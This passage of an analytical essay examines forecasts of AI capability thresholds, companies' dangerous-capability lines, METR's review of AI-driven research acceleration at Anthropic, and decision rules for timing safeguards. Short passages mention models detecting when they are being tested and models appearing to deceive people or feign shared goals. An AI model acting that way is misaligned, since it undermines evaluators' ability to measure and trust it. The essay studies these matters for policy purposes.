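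By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, Cotra guessed instead that horizons would exceed 100 hours by December. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured, November's 27-hour horizon would grow to about 35 hours by the end of the year, still within the 15 to 40 hours Cotra had considered likely in January. The comparison is rough because the November tasks were harder, but Cotra seems to have overreacted in March to one noisy measurement.

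Cotra also suggested that very long horizons may not matter much. People usually divide months-long projects into smaller pieces, so an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any length. She doubted this would fully work, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

Her other January forecasts covered games, video, mathematics and organizing events. In each area she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing a harder one. By mid-August, models had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 Olympiad. They had not organized a wedding, and it was unclear whether they could organize a child's birthday party. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

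Some forecasts were hard to judge. Cotra had given a 20% chance that AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By August AI had solved more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write such a paper. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and judged that AI had met the threshold in spirit. The event had seemed specific when she wrote it down, but people still disagreed about what the threshold meant.

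*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions for its authors to measure how closely events were following it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, later data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the forecasters had intended, but only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

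A slower pace delays later events in the scenario. If an event was due m months after publication and everything runs at a fraction p of the predicted pace, it will happen after

m/p months

In the scenario, AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this progression would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from around August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further.

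These dates assume that the scenario set its thresholds correctly. Most of the graded predictions concern benchmarks, revenue and compute, so they test its trends. Nobody can yet test whether the levels it associates with automated coding are high enough.

### Known thresholds and new methods

The table compares the cases by whether the threshold was on the trend's own scale and whether developers changed their methods before the event.

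| Case | Threshold on the trend's scale? | New method? | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Yes | No major change | 1998 | 1997 |
| Go champion | Yes | Yes | about 2024 | 2016 |
| Brain-equivalent computing | Only through an estimate of the brain | Yes | Supercomputers by 2010 | Early 2000s, without the ability |
| 50% on MATH | Yes | Yes | 2025 | 2022 |
| Olympiad gold | Known score, but no trend | Yes | 8% or at least 16% by 2025 | 2025 |
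| 24-hour time horizon | Yes | Harder test tasks | End of 2026 | 27 hours by November |
| *AI 2027*'s measured trends | Not applicable | No major change | Full pace | 65% to 75% of that pace |

The chess forecast is the only long-range one here with a known threshold and no major change of method, and it was off by about a year. Forecasters knew the thresholds for Go and MATH just as well, but they predicted dates that were several years too late because new methods broke the trend. Moravec's trend held for decades, but reaching his threshold did not produce the ability he predicted. Most of the error in the biological anchors forecast came from underestimating how fast methods would improve.

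Seven cases can't establish a rule, and changes of method are much easier to see afterward than beforehand, but a forecaster can allow for them. Suppose a trend puts an event ten years away, and each year there is a 10% chance that someone finds a method that makes it happen one year later. The event then has a 61% chance of happening before the trend's date, and the median wait falls from ten years to between seven and eight. An allowance like this would have made the Go forecast less wrong, though nobody had a good way to estimate the yearly chance. Trends can also stall, as progress in Go programs did after 1997, and allowing for that would make the median later again.

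### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember AlphaGo and Minerva because they were surprising. Forecasts that are about right rarely get articles written about them, so a list of famous cases exaggerates how often forecasters miss sudden progress.

Forecasts look better when the evidence is less selected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results.

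| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact even though the score started near zero. But OpenAI announced a score of about 24% soon after the survey opened, so some forecasters may have known that the score was no longer near zero. The largest error was on cybersecurity, where people most want early warning. Cotra took part in the same survey and overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

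The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament covers a wider range of subjects, with 38 questions resolved so far. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, including Olympiad gold, and experts had given 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

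Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Extrapolation is hard to beat on such questions, but that doesn't show that it can predict when AI will cross a capability threshold.

The choice of milestones introduces another bias. Cotra notes that she chose hers partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Chess, Go and mathematics all have clear rules for deciding who won or whether an answer is right. None of the cases in the table involves automating a job, and some well-known forecasts of job automation were too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten,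 but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology.

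## Telling whether a dangerous-capability line has been crossed

A developer that is wrong about whether its model has crossed a dangerous-capability line may find out only when someone uses the model to do harm. The leading companies therefore test each new model to decide whether it needs stricter safeguards, instead of relying on a forecast date. But the test results are often inconclusive. At Anthropic in 2026, eleven weeks of access to internal data did not settle whether the company had crossed one of its own lines.

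### Where three companies draw their lines

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lines for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. It doesn't define how much help is significant, so two careful testers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the line.

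The table compares Anthropic's lines with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic training; higher line: replacing the rare experts who could design new weapons | Meaningful help for novices in making known weapons; higher line: helping experts make new ones | Enough help for groups with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm |
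| Cyberattack | No line | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | Enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Automated AI research | AI that could replace all of the company's researchers, or AI progress at twice the earlier pace | Like giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant; higher line: full automation, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | Progress well above historical rates, or AI that could replace any team of AI researchers |

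Only the lines for AI research include a measurable rate, and the companies chose different rates. If AI tripled a developer's rate of progress, the developer would have crossed Anthropic's line but not OpenAI's.

The consequences of crossing a line have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the safeguards it plans to adopt from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the stricter ones on its own.

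### Testing on a schedule

A developer that tests finished models doesn't have to predict when one will cross a line, but a model can still cross it between two tests.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute had risen fourfold, and at least every three months. The company also meant to set its warning level a factor of six below the line. Under its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute.

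Suppose a model trained with effective compute C just misses Anthropic's warning level. The next test comes at 4C and the line is at 6C, so when the developer gets its warning, effective compute can still grow 1.5-fold before reaching the line. The table converts these factors into months. The first two growth rates are estimates from earlier sections, and the third is the 30-fold rate adjusted for progress running twice as fast.

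| Yearly growth in effective compute | Between tests (4-fold) | Warning level to line (6-fold) | Left after a late warning (1.5-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold | 7.0 months | 9.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 30-fold | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 1.4 months |
| 900-fold | 2.4 months | 3.2 months | 0.7 months |

A developer that needs eighteen months to secure its systems against theft would have to start long before any of these warnings.

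A developer can put a warning level a factor of six below the line only if it knows where the line is in effective compute. According to premise 4 of the objection, the trend does not supply that number. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its methods could not predict this buffer with confidence, and that in one area of risk it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the danger minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

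Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" on its tests to flag models that could reach a dangerous-capability line before the next round of testing. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack, though the company judged that the model had not reached the line.

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, with no trigger based on a fixed multiple of compute. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analyzed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a line.

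### Failing to rule out a crossing

It is fairly easy to show that a weak model is below a dangerous-capability line. Testers give it tasks that are simpler than the dangerous one, and if it fails those, it presumably can't do the harder one either. Once a model passes the simpler tasks, testers can no longer rule out the danger this way, but they haven't shown that the model is dangerous. A model that can answer exam questions about viruses may still be unable to help a novice grow one. The most direct proof would be to let novices try to build a weapon with the model's help, which no responsible developer will do.

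Even a model that fails every attempt may not be safely below the line. If it fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. After 100 straight failures, it could be as high as 3%. A developer that considers a 1% success rate dangerous needs about 300 failures in a row to be confident that the rate is lower. These figures apply only to the way the testers used the model. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought it was unlikely to have underestimated the model's abilities by much.

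The policy therefore has to assign the burden of proof. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from every line, so a model that might have crossed one did not qualify.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic faced that situation the same month with Claude Opus 4. In one trial, small groups of people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored about 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored about 63%. The plans were substantially better with Opus 4, but a written plan is only one part of making a weapon.

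Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous biological requests. It called the step precautionary and provisional. It had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the dangerous-capability line, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released on the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards.

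OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards. OpenAI defined that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this.

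Each decision marks when a company stopped being confident that its model was below the line. The crossing itself may have come months later, or not at all with that model. But for planning, the loss of confidence may be more useful to forecast. It depends on scores in existing tests, so a developer can fit curves to earlier models' scores and estimate when the tests will no longer rule out the danger.

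Anthropic could act without proof because its safeguards were ready. It had described its plans for them in October 2024, when its teams were already building the filters. Filters can also block legitimate biologists, and how to weigh that drawback of the decisions against the danger is a separate question.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For a line based on AI research ability, a developer has to measure its own rate of progress as well as what its models can do. Anthropic found this hard even with an easier line, AI that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that line, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed the "Risks from automated R&D" section of Anthropic's February risk report and found in May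 that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the small sample and the framing of a staff survey.

METR then got much closer access. Between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had staff inside Anthropic whose combined hours came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

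METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean the data understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

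Internal data on unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue this.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain about this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

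Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public and redacted most of the key evidence. METR reports that Anthropic's stated reason was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

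The redactions are a good reason to be cautious about the 80% figure in particular. More public evidence supports the twofold estimate, but it comes from benchmarks that Anthropic's models have increasingly saturated, and METR itself is unsure how the estimate relates to ability at real work.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own line

Under Anthropic's policy, meeting either of two conditions crosses the line for AI research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost. METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

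The other is a "dramatic acceleration". The company must observe or expect AI progress at double the fastest sustained rate it achieved without much help from AI, and it must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the normal rate would correspond to growth of 17-fold to 729-fold a year.

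METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold ratio of 2. If the uncertainty in the index is distributed roughly as its interval suggests, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The comparison is also inexact because the policy calls for a baseline covering at least three generations of models with little help from AI. The true acceleration is larger than METR's estimate if AI was already helping in 2025, since the baseline would then be too fast, and smaller if progress in that period was unusually slow for other reasons.

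The condition about the cause is much easier to meet, since anything near 80% would be a substantial share of the speedup to attribute to AI. If the policy required AI alone to double the pace of progress, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the baseline with AI's share at 80%.

The word "double" was also ambiguous until April 2026, when Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In the company's ninefold example, compute and better methods each contribute a factor of three, so doubling the total pace without more compute would require methods to improve three times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the pace of methods rises with the square root of researchers' speed. Under that model, tripling the pace of methods would take researchers who work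 nine times as fast. If researchers only doubled their speed, methods would improve 1.4 times as fast and total progress would be 1.2 times the baseline. If "double" had referred to productivity, Anthropic would have crossed the line well before METR arrived.

People with access to similar facts reached different conclusions in 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Benzinga (2026) adds that Anthropic had become less confident in its conclusion because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

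METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The next day, Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, compared the public report with the policy and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the line for dramatic acceleration.

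*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a document of 9 November in which Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

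The crossing could therefore have happened in July, in the autumn or not yet, depending on whether a plausible, measured or expected crossing counts. More data would narrow the range of 1.3 to 3, but it would not settle which kind of crossing counts. The policy lets the company act on what it expects, so the decision rested partly on a forecast, although the system was meant to rely on tests. That was probably sensible, because by the time a company had clearly measured doubled progress, it would already have been moving at that speed for months.

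Better records would still help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and may not reflect how much research AI does in practice. They recommend that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how research spending is split between people and computing. Companies could share the sensitive figures only with auditors or governments, who could then check a claim without the evidence becoming public.

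### Lines drawn in compute

Lawmakers have mostly made the opposite choice. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Lines defined by training compute are easy to date, but nobody can date a line for biological weapons capability to within six months. A threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP, for example, would be 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. If training compute grows fourfold to sixfold a year, which is Epoch AI's 90% interval, the first model would cross that threshold between 1.7 and 2.2 years after Grok 4.

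Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. They argued, among other things, that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and that regulators can check the figure against chips and bills without seeing the company's research. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. They recommend using a threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger.

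The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in the same year that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for compute thresholds to work well. The clearest problem is that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If methods have since improved sixfold a year, an ability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP at that time needs about 5 × 10²² now, or about 4 × 10²³ if they have improved threefold a year. Either way, a developer could reach it with a model far below the threshold. Developers can also add ability by letting a model compute for longer while it is in use, which a limit on training compute does not capture.

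Lawmakers can adjust the threshold, but they would have to decide what it is for. They would have to raise it every year to keep tracking the most advanced models, or lower it to keep tracking a fixed level of danger. Lowering it would soon extend the law to hundreds of small developers. Hooker's criticism is strongest against a threshold meant to do both.

A compute threshold can be less accurate when it is used as a first filter, because exceeding it only leads to further checks. The EU's law works roughly this way. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has to test it for systemic risks and reduce those it finds. The developer then has to decide, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, what to do when the tests can't rule out the danger.

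## Decisions when the crossing cannot be dated

A developer whose tests can't rule out danger has to decide whether to pay for protection now or a little later. It can decide without knowing when its model will cross the threshold, by comparing the cost of protection with the chance of needing it. Forecasters can often estimate that chance even when they can't give a date.

### When protection should start

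Suppose that protection costs c a year, and that a crossing without it would cause a loss of L. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance per year of a crossing if none has happened yet. Delaying protection for a short time Δ saves cΔ, but it carries a chance hΔ of an unprotected crossing, and so an expected loss of hΔL. Further delay is therefore a mistake once

h × L > c

This works as a rule for when to start protection if the hazard is rising, because protection that is worth its cost today will still be worth it next year. If the hazard might fall, a planner also has to consider when to stop.

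The hazard depends on the threshold distribution and on the speed of growth:

h = v × f(x)/(1 − F(x))

Here x is the logarithm of today's effective compute, v is the growth of that compute in orders of magnitude per year, f(x) is the probability per order of magnitude that the threshold lies at today's level, and 1 − F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies above it.

In the earlier example, the median threshold is four orders of magnitude above today's effective compute, with a standard deviation of 2. At today's level f(x) is 2.7% and 1 − F(x) is 97.7%, so the hazard is about 2.8% for each order of magnitude. At tenfold growth, that is 2.8% a year. If protection costs 2% of L a year, it should already be running, although the median crossing is about four years away. At 3.6-fold growth, the hazard is only 1.5% a year and will reach 2% in about half a year.

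| Yearly cost of protection, as a share of L | Start at tenfold growth | Start at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 months ago | 9 months ago |
| 2% | 4 months ago | in 6 months |
| 5% | in 7 months | in 2.4 years |
| 10% | in 1.5 years | in 4.2 years |
| 20% | in 2.5 years | in 6.7 years |

These dates depend more on the early part of the distribution than on its median. At tenfold growth, a forecaster with the same median but a standard deviation of 1 would put today's hazard at about 0.01% a year, and would wait about a year and a half before starting protection that costs 2% of L. With a standard deviation of 4, the forecaster would put today's hazard at 7% a year. Someone who is less sure where the threshold lies may therefore have more reason to act now.

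Protection also takes time to build, so if it takes b years, work has to begin b years before the date in the table. At tenfold growth, a developer that needs eighteen months to secure its systems, and whose protection costs 10% of L a year, should start today. If the cost is 5%, it should have started 11 months ago. Even if it starts now, there is about an 8% chance that the crossing will come before the work is finished.

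The same comparison applies to milder events. Suppose a law firm can pay an extra $3,000 a year for a lease it can end early, and ending it would save the firm $60,000 if AI took over its paralegal's work. The extra rent is worth paying in any year when the chance of AI taking over that work is above 5%.

### Unknown tipping points in the climate

Climate economists have studied a similar problem. Warming may push part of the climate past a tipping point, causing abrupt and irreversible change, but nobody knows at what temperature. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, simulated a policymaker who learns about the threshold by observing the climate's response in each period. If the planet reaches a new temperature without tipping, the policymaker can rule out thresholds below it, just as an AI forecaster rules out levels of effective compute that developers have already passed.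 In the simulations, the risk of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grew over time, and lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

Stronger action was optimal in later models. In *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), uncertain tipping points nearly doubled today's best carbon tax, and the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century rose by nearly 150%. *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* modeled five tipping points, some of which make others more likely. With these included, the estimated harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide rose from $15 to $116. All three models support acting before the threshold is known, but how strongly to act depends on the assumed losses, how the tipping points interact and how much policymakers dislike risk.

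The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Better methods lower the compute needed for a given ability, whereas the temperature at which an ice sheet collapses doesn't fall as technology improves. Passing a given level of training compute safely is therefore weak evidence about next year's models at the same level, and even an old model may cross a threshold after further post-training. Using effective compute avoids part of this problem, but forecasters then have to estimate the gain from better methods. AI companies are also spending heavily to reach some capability thresholds, such as automating research, whereas climate policymakers don't want to reach a tipping point.

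In both fields, people may not notice a crossing immediately. Tankov (2025) modeled climate policy under an uncertain carbon budget, when noisy measurements make tipping hard to detect. The best policy in the model alternated between strong and weak periods as the estimated danger rose and fell. Such a policy would work badly for AI safeguards that take eighteen months to build, because a developer that started and stopped work after each ambiguous test might never finish them.

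### Slowing the approach

A climate policymaker can reduce the yearly hazard by slowing the rise in temperature, and a regulator could similarly try to slow AI. In the earlier example, reducing growth from tenfold to 3.6-fold a year nearly halves today's hazard. The chance of crossing the threshold somewhere in the next four orders of magnitude is still about 50%, but it is spread over more years. Slower growth therefore helps if people use the extra time to learn or to build protection.

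In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) studied how a regulator should slow a company when both are still learning whether a technology is dangerous. They assumed that scaling up can't be undone. They also assumed that the company knows at least as much as the regulator, but gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. The regulator can learn by letting the company scale up, which risks harm, or by waiting, which delays the benefits.

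An adaptive speed limit provably gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps how far the company may scale in each period and adjusts the next cap as evidence arrives. The company can go more slowly if it discovers a danger that the regulator can't see, and because the company has so much to gain from scaling, any slowdown it prefers also benefits society. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. But the proof doesn't provide the speed itself, so the regulator has to work that out from its own estimate of the danger, which is what people disagree about.

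In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examined a different obstacle: nobody knows how long safety research will take. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. Its hazard is the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of control, not of crossing a threshold. Gan took the main figures from the AI Futures Project, including 18 months for this period at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe during it. These figures are judgments, and other forecasters put the chance of catastrophe much lower.

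A regulator in the model wants to keep the combined hazard from three companies below about 5% a month, and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival can't overtake them. Without any safety research, the final model would exceed this ceiling by a factor of 57, so researchers must halve the hazard 5.8 times. If every chip worked on safety, each halving would take about three months at Gan's central estimate of productivity. Therefore

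minimum time = 17.2 months/a

where a is the true productivity of safety research divided by that estimate. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If a is below 0.57, no policy can meet both limits.

Gan also found a policy that meets them whenever a is at least 0.69. The developer spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its total compute has quadrupled by then, so the schedule requires only a quarter of the share of compute it would have originally, and the developer can use the rest for safety. At a = 0.69, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers receive no value for the first two years and 13% less over five years.

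The timing of a pause also matters, because a pause that starts after the hazard has passed the ceiling can't undo the risk already taken. At full speed, the hazard in Gan's model passes the ceiling after 13 months, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. The policy starts when the Automated Coder arrives, so a regulator can adopt it without predicting the date, but has to recognize the arrival when it happens.

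### Commitments triggered by tests

An if-then commitment is also triggered by an event rather than a date. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the general form, in which a developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delaying the model if they are not.

In the main example, the trigger is a model whose advice could give someone with no relevant expertise a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. That person might have a college education, about $50,000 and six months. Once a model can do this, the developer may release it only if a determined user could not get such advice from the released version, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

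People who disagree about when the ability will arrive can accept the same commitment, since those who expect it soon also expect safeguards soon, and those who think it is decades away expect to fund little more than testing.

Karnofsky expects companies that make this commitment to still predict when their models will reach the trigger, so that they can hire people and build safeguards in time. A company that gets this wrong has to pause or break its promise. Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would probably not stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities. He also suggested escape clauses for a company whose less careful rivals are about to overtake it.

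The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that this approach has, in a sense, already failed. If people had written commitments in 2020, they might have promised to pause once AI seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. This is some evidence against the approach, but nobody made those promises, and it is easy in hindsight to choose triggers that have been met. People would also have had plenty of room to disagree about whether a model "seemed to deceive people".

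Sarma and colleagues are cautious about automatic triggers for the same reason. AI has passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. They prefer triggers that make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are easier to agree on because officials don't have to choose the response in advance, but they give less protection because officials may reconsider and do nothing.

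### How wide a safety margin to leave

To avoid discovering a crossing too late, a developer can act on a warning level some distance below the dangerous one. If protection takes b years to build and i years pass between tests, the warning level has to be lower by a factor of at least

g^(b + i)

where g is the yearly growth in effective compute. With eighteen months to build and a test every three months, the factor is about 9 at 3.6-fold growth, 56 at tenfold growth and nearly 400 at 30-fold growth. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold margin.

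With a wide margin, the developer pays for protection it may not need for some time. Karnofsky suggests basing the margin on test results instead of effective compute, so that safeguards come into force when a model passes tests easier than the dangerous task. The developer then doesn't have to know the threshold in effective compute. But nobody knows how many months separate a model that answers exam questions about viruses from one that can help a novice grow them.

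When a test is inconclusive, the developer has to allow for the possibility that its model has already crossed the line. Suppose the chance of this is p, and an unprotected model above the line would cause expected damage of D a year. Protection is then worth its cost if

p × D > c

If D is $1 billion and protection costs $50 million a year, the developer should turn it on once p exceeds 5%. Anthropic and OpenAI followed similar reasoning in 2025, when they applied stricter safeguards without having shown that their models were dangerous.

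### Plans for both early and late dates

A developer can depend less on forecasts by building protection early and turning it on later. Suppose building takes eighteen months and costs 3% of L, running the protection costs another 2% of L a year, and tests give six months' warning of a crossing. The table shows the total cost up to the crossing, including any loss, as a percentage of L.

| Plan | Crossing in 2 years | Crossing in 8 years |
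|---|---|---|
| Build now and run as soon as possible | 4 | 16 |
| Build now and run after a warning | 4 | 4 |
| Build after a warning | 103 | 103 |

Building the protection now but turning it on only after a warning does well whether the crossing is two or eight years away, but only if the test works. If the test has a 10% chance of missing the crossing, the expected cost of this plan rises to about 14. That is still slightly better than running the protection continuously if the crossing is eight years away, but much worse if it is two years away. If the chance of a miss is above 12%, continuous protection is better in both cases.

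Governments can also prepare in ways that don't depend on a date. Sarma and colleagues recommend hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems, tracking their abilities and setting up forums for international cooperation, all of which would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. They contrast these steps with measures that depend on a date, such as strict safety rules that make sense only if the danger is close.

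Even help for displaced workers, which can wait until job losses are visible, needs some early preparation, because the payment system may take years of legislation to create. Sarma and colleagues add that if the shortest forecasts are right, many useful preparations will not be ready in time, so they recommend starting immediately on those that can be finished quickly.

### Waiting for better evidence

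Someone who doubts all of these estimates may prefer to wait for better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious danger.

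The hazard rule gives a rough comparison of the saving and the expected loss from waiting. In the example with tenfold growth, waiting one year saves the 2% of L that protection would have cost. The chance of a crossing during that year is about 4.5%, so the expected loss is about 4.5% of L, more than twice the saving.

The evidence would have to be very useful to justify waiting for it, and a developer can usually collect it with the protection running. If the threshold turns out to be far away, the developer can turn the protection off. Waiting makes more sense when protection is hard to reverse, as with a badly designed law, or when the protection would prevent people from learning.

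Better evidence may not arrive, either. Pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, and models have become better at detecting tests. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests treating safety measures as AI companies treat their products, releasing imperfect versions early and improving them. This works well for tests and security, which a company can revise every few months, but less well for laws.

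### The case against acting early

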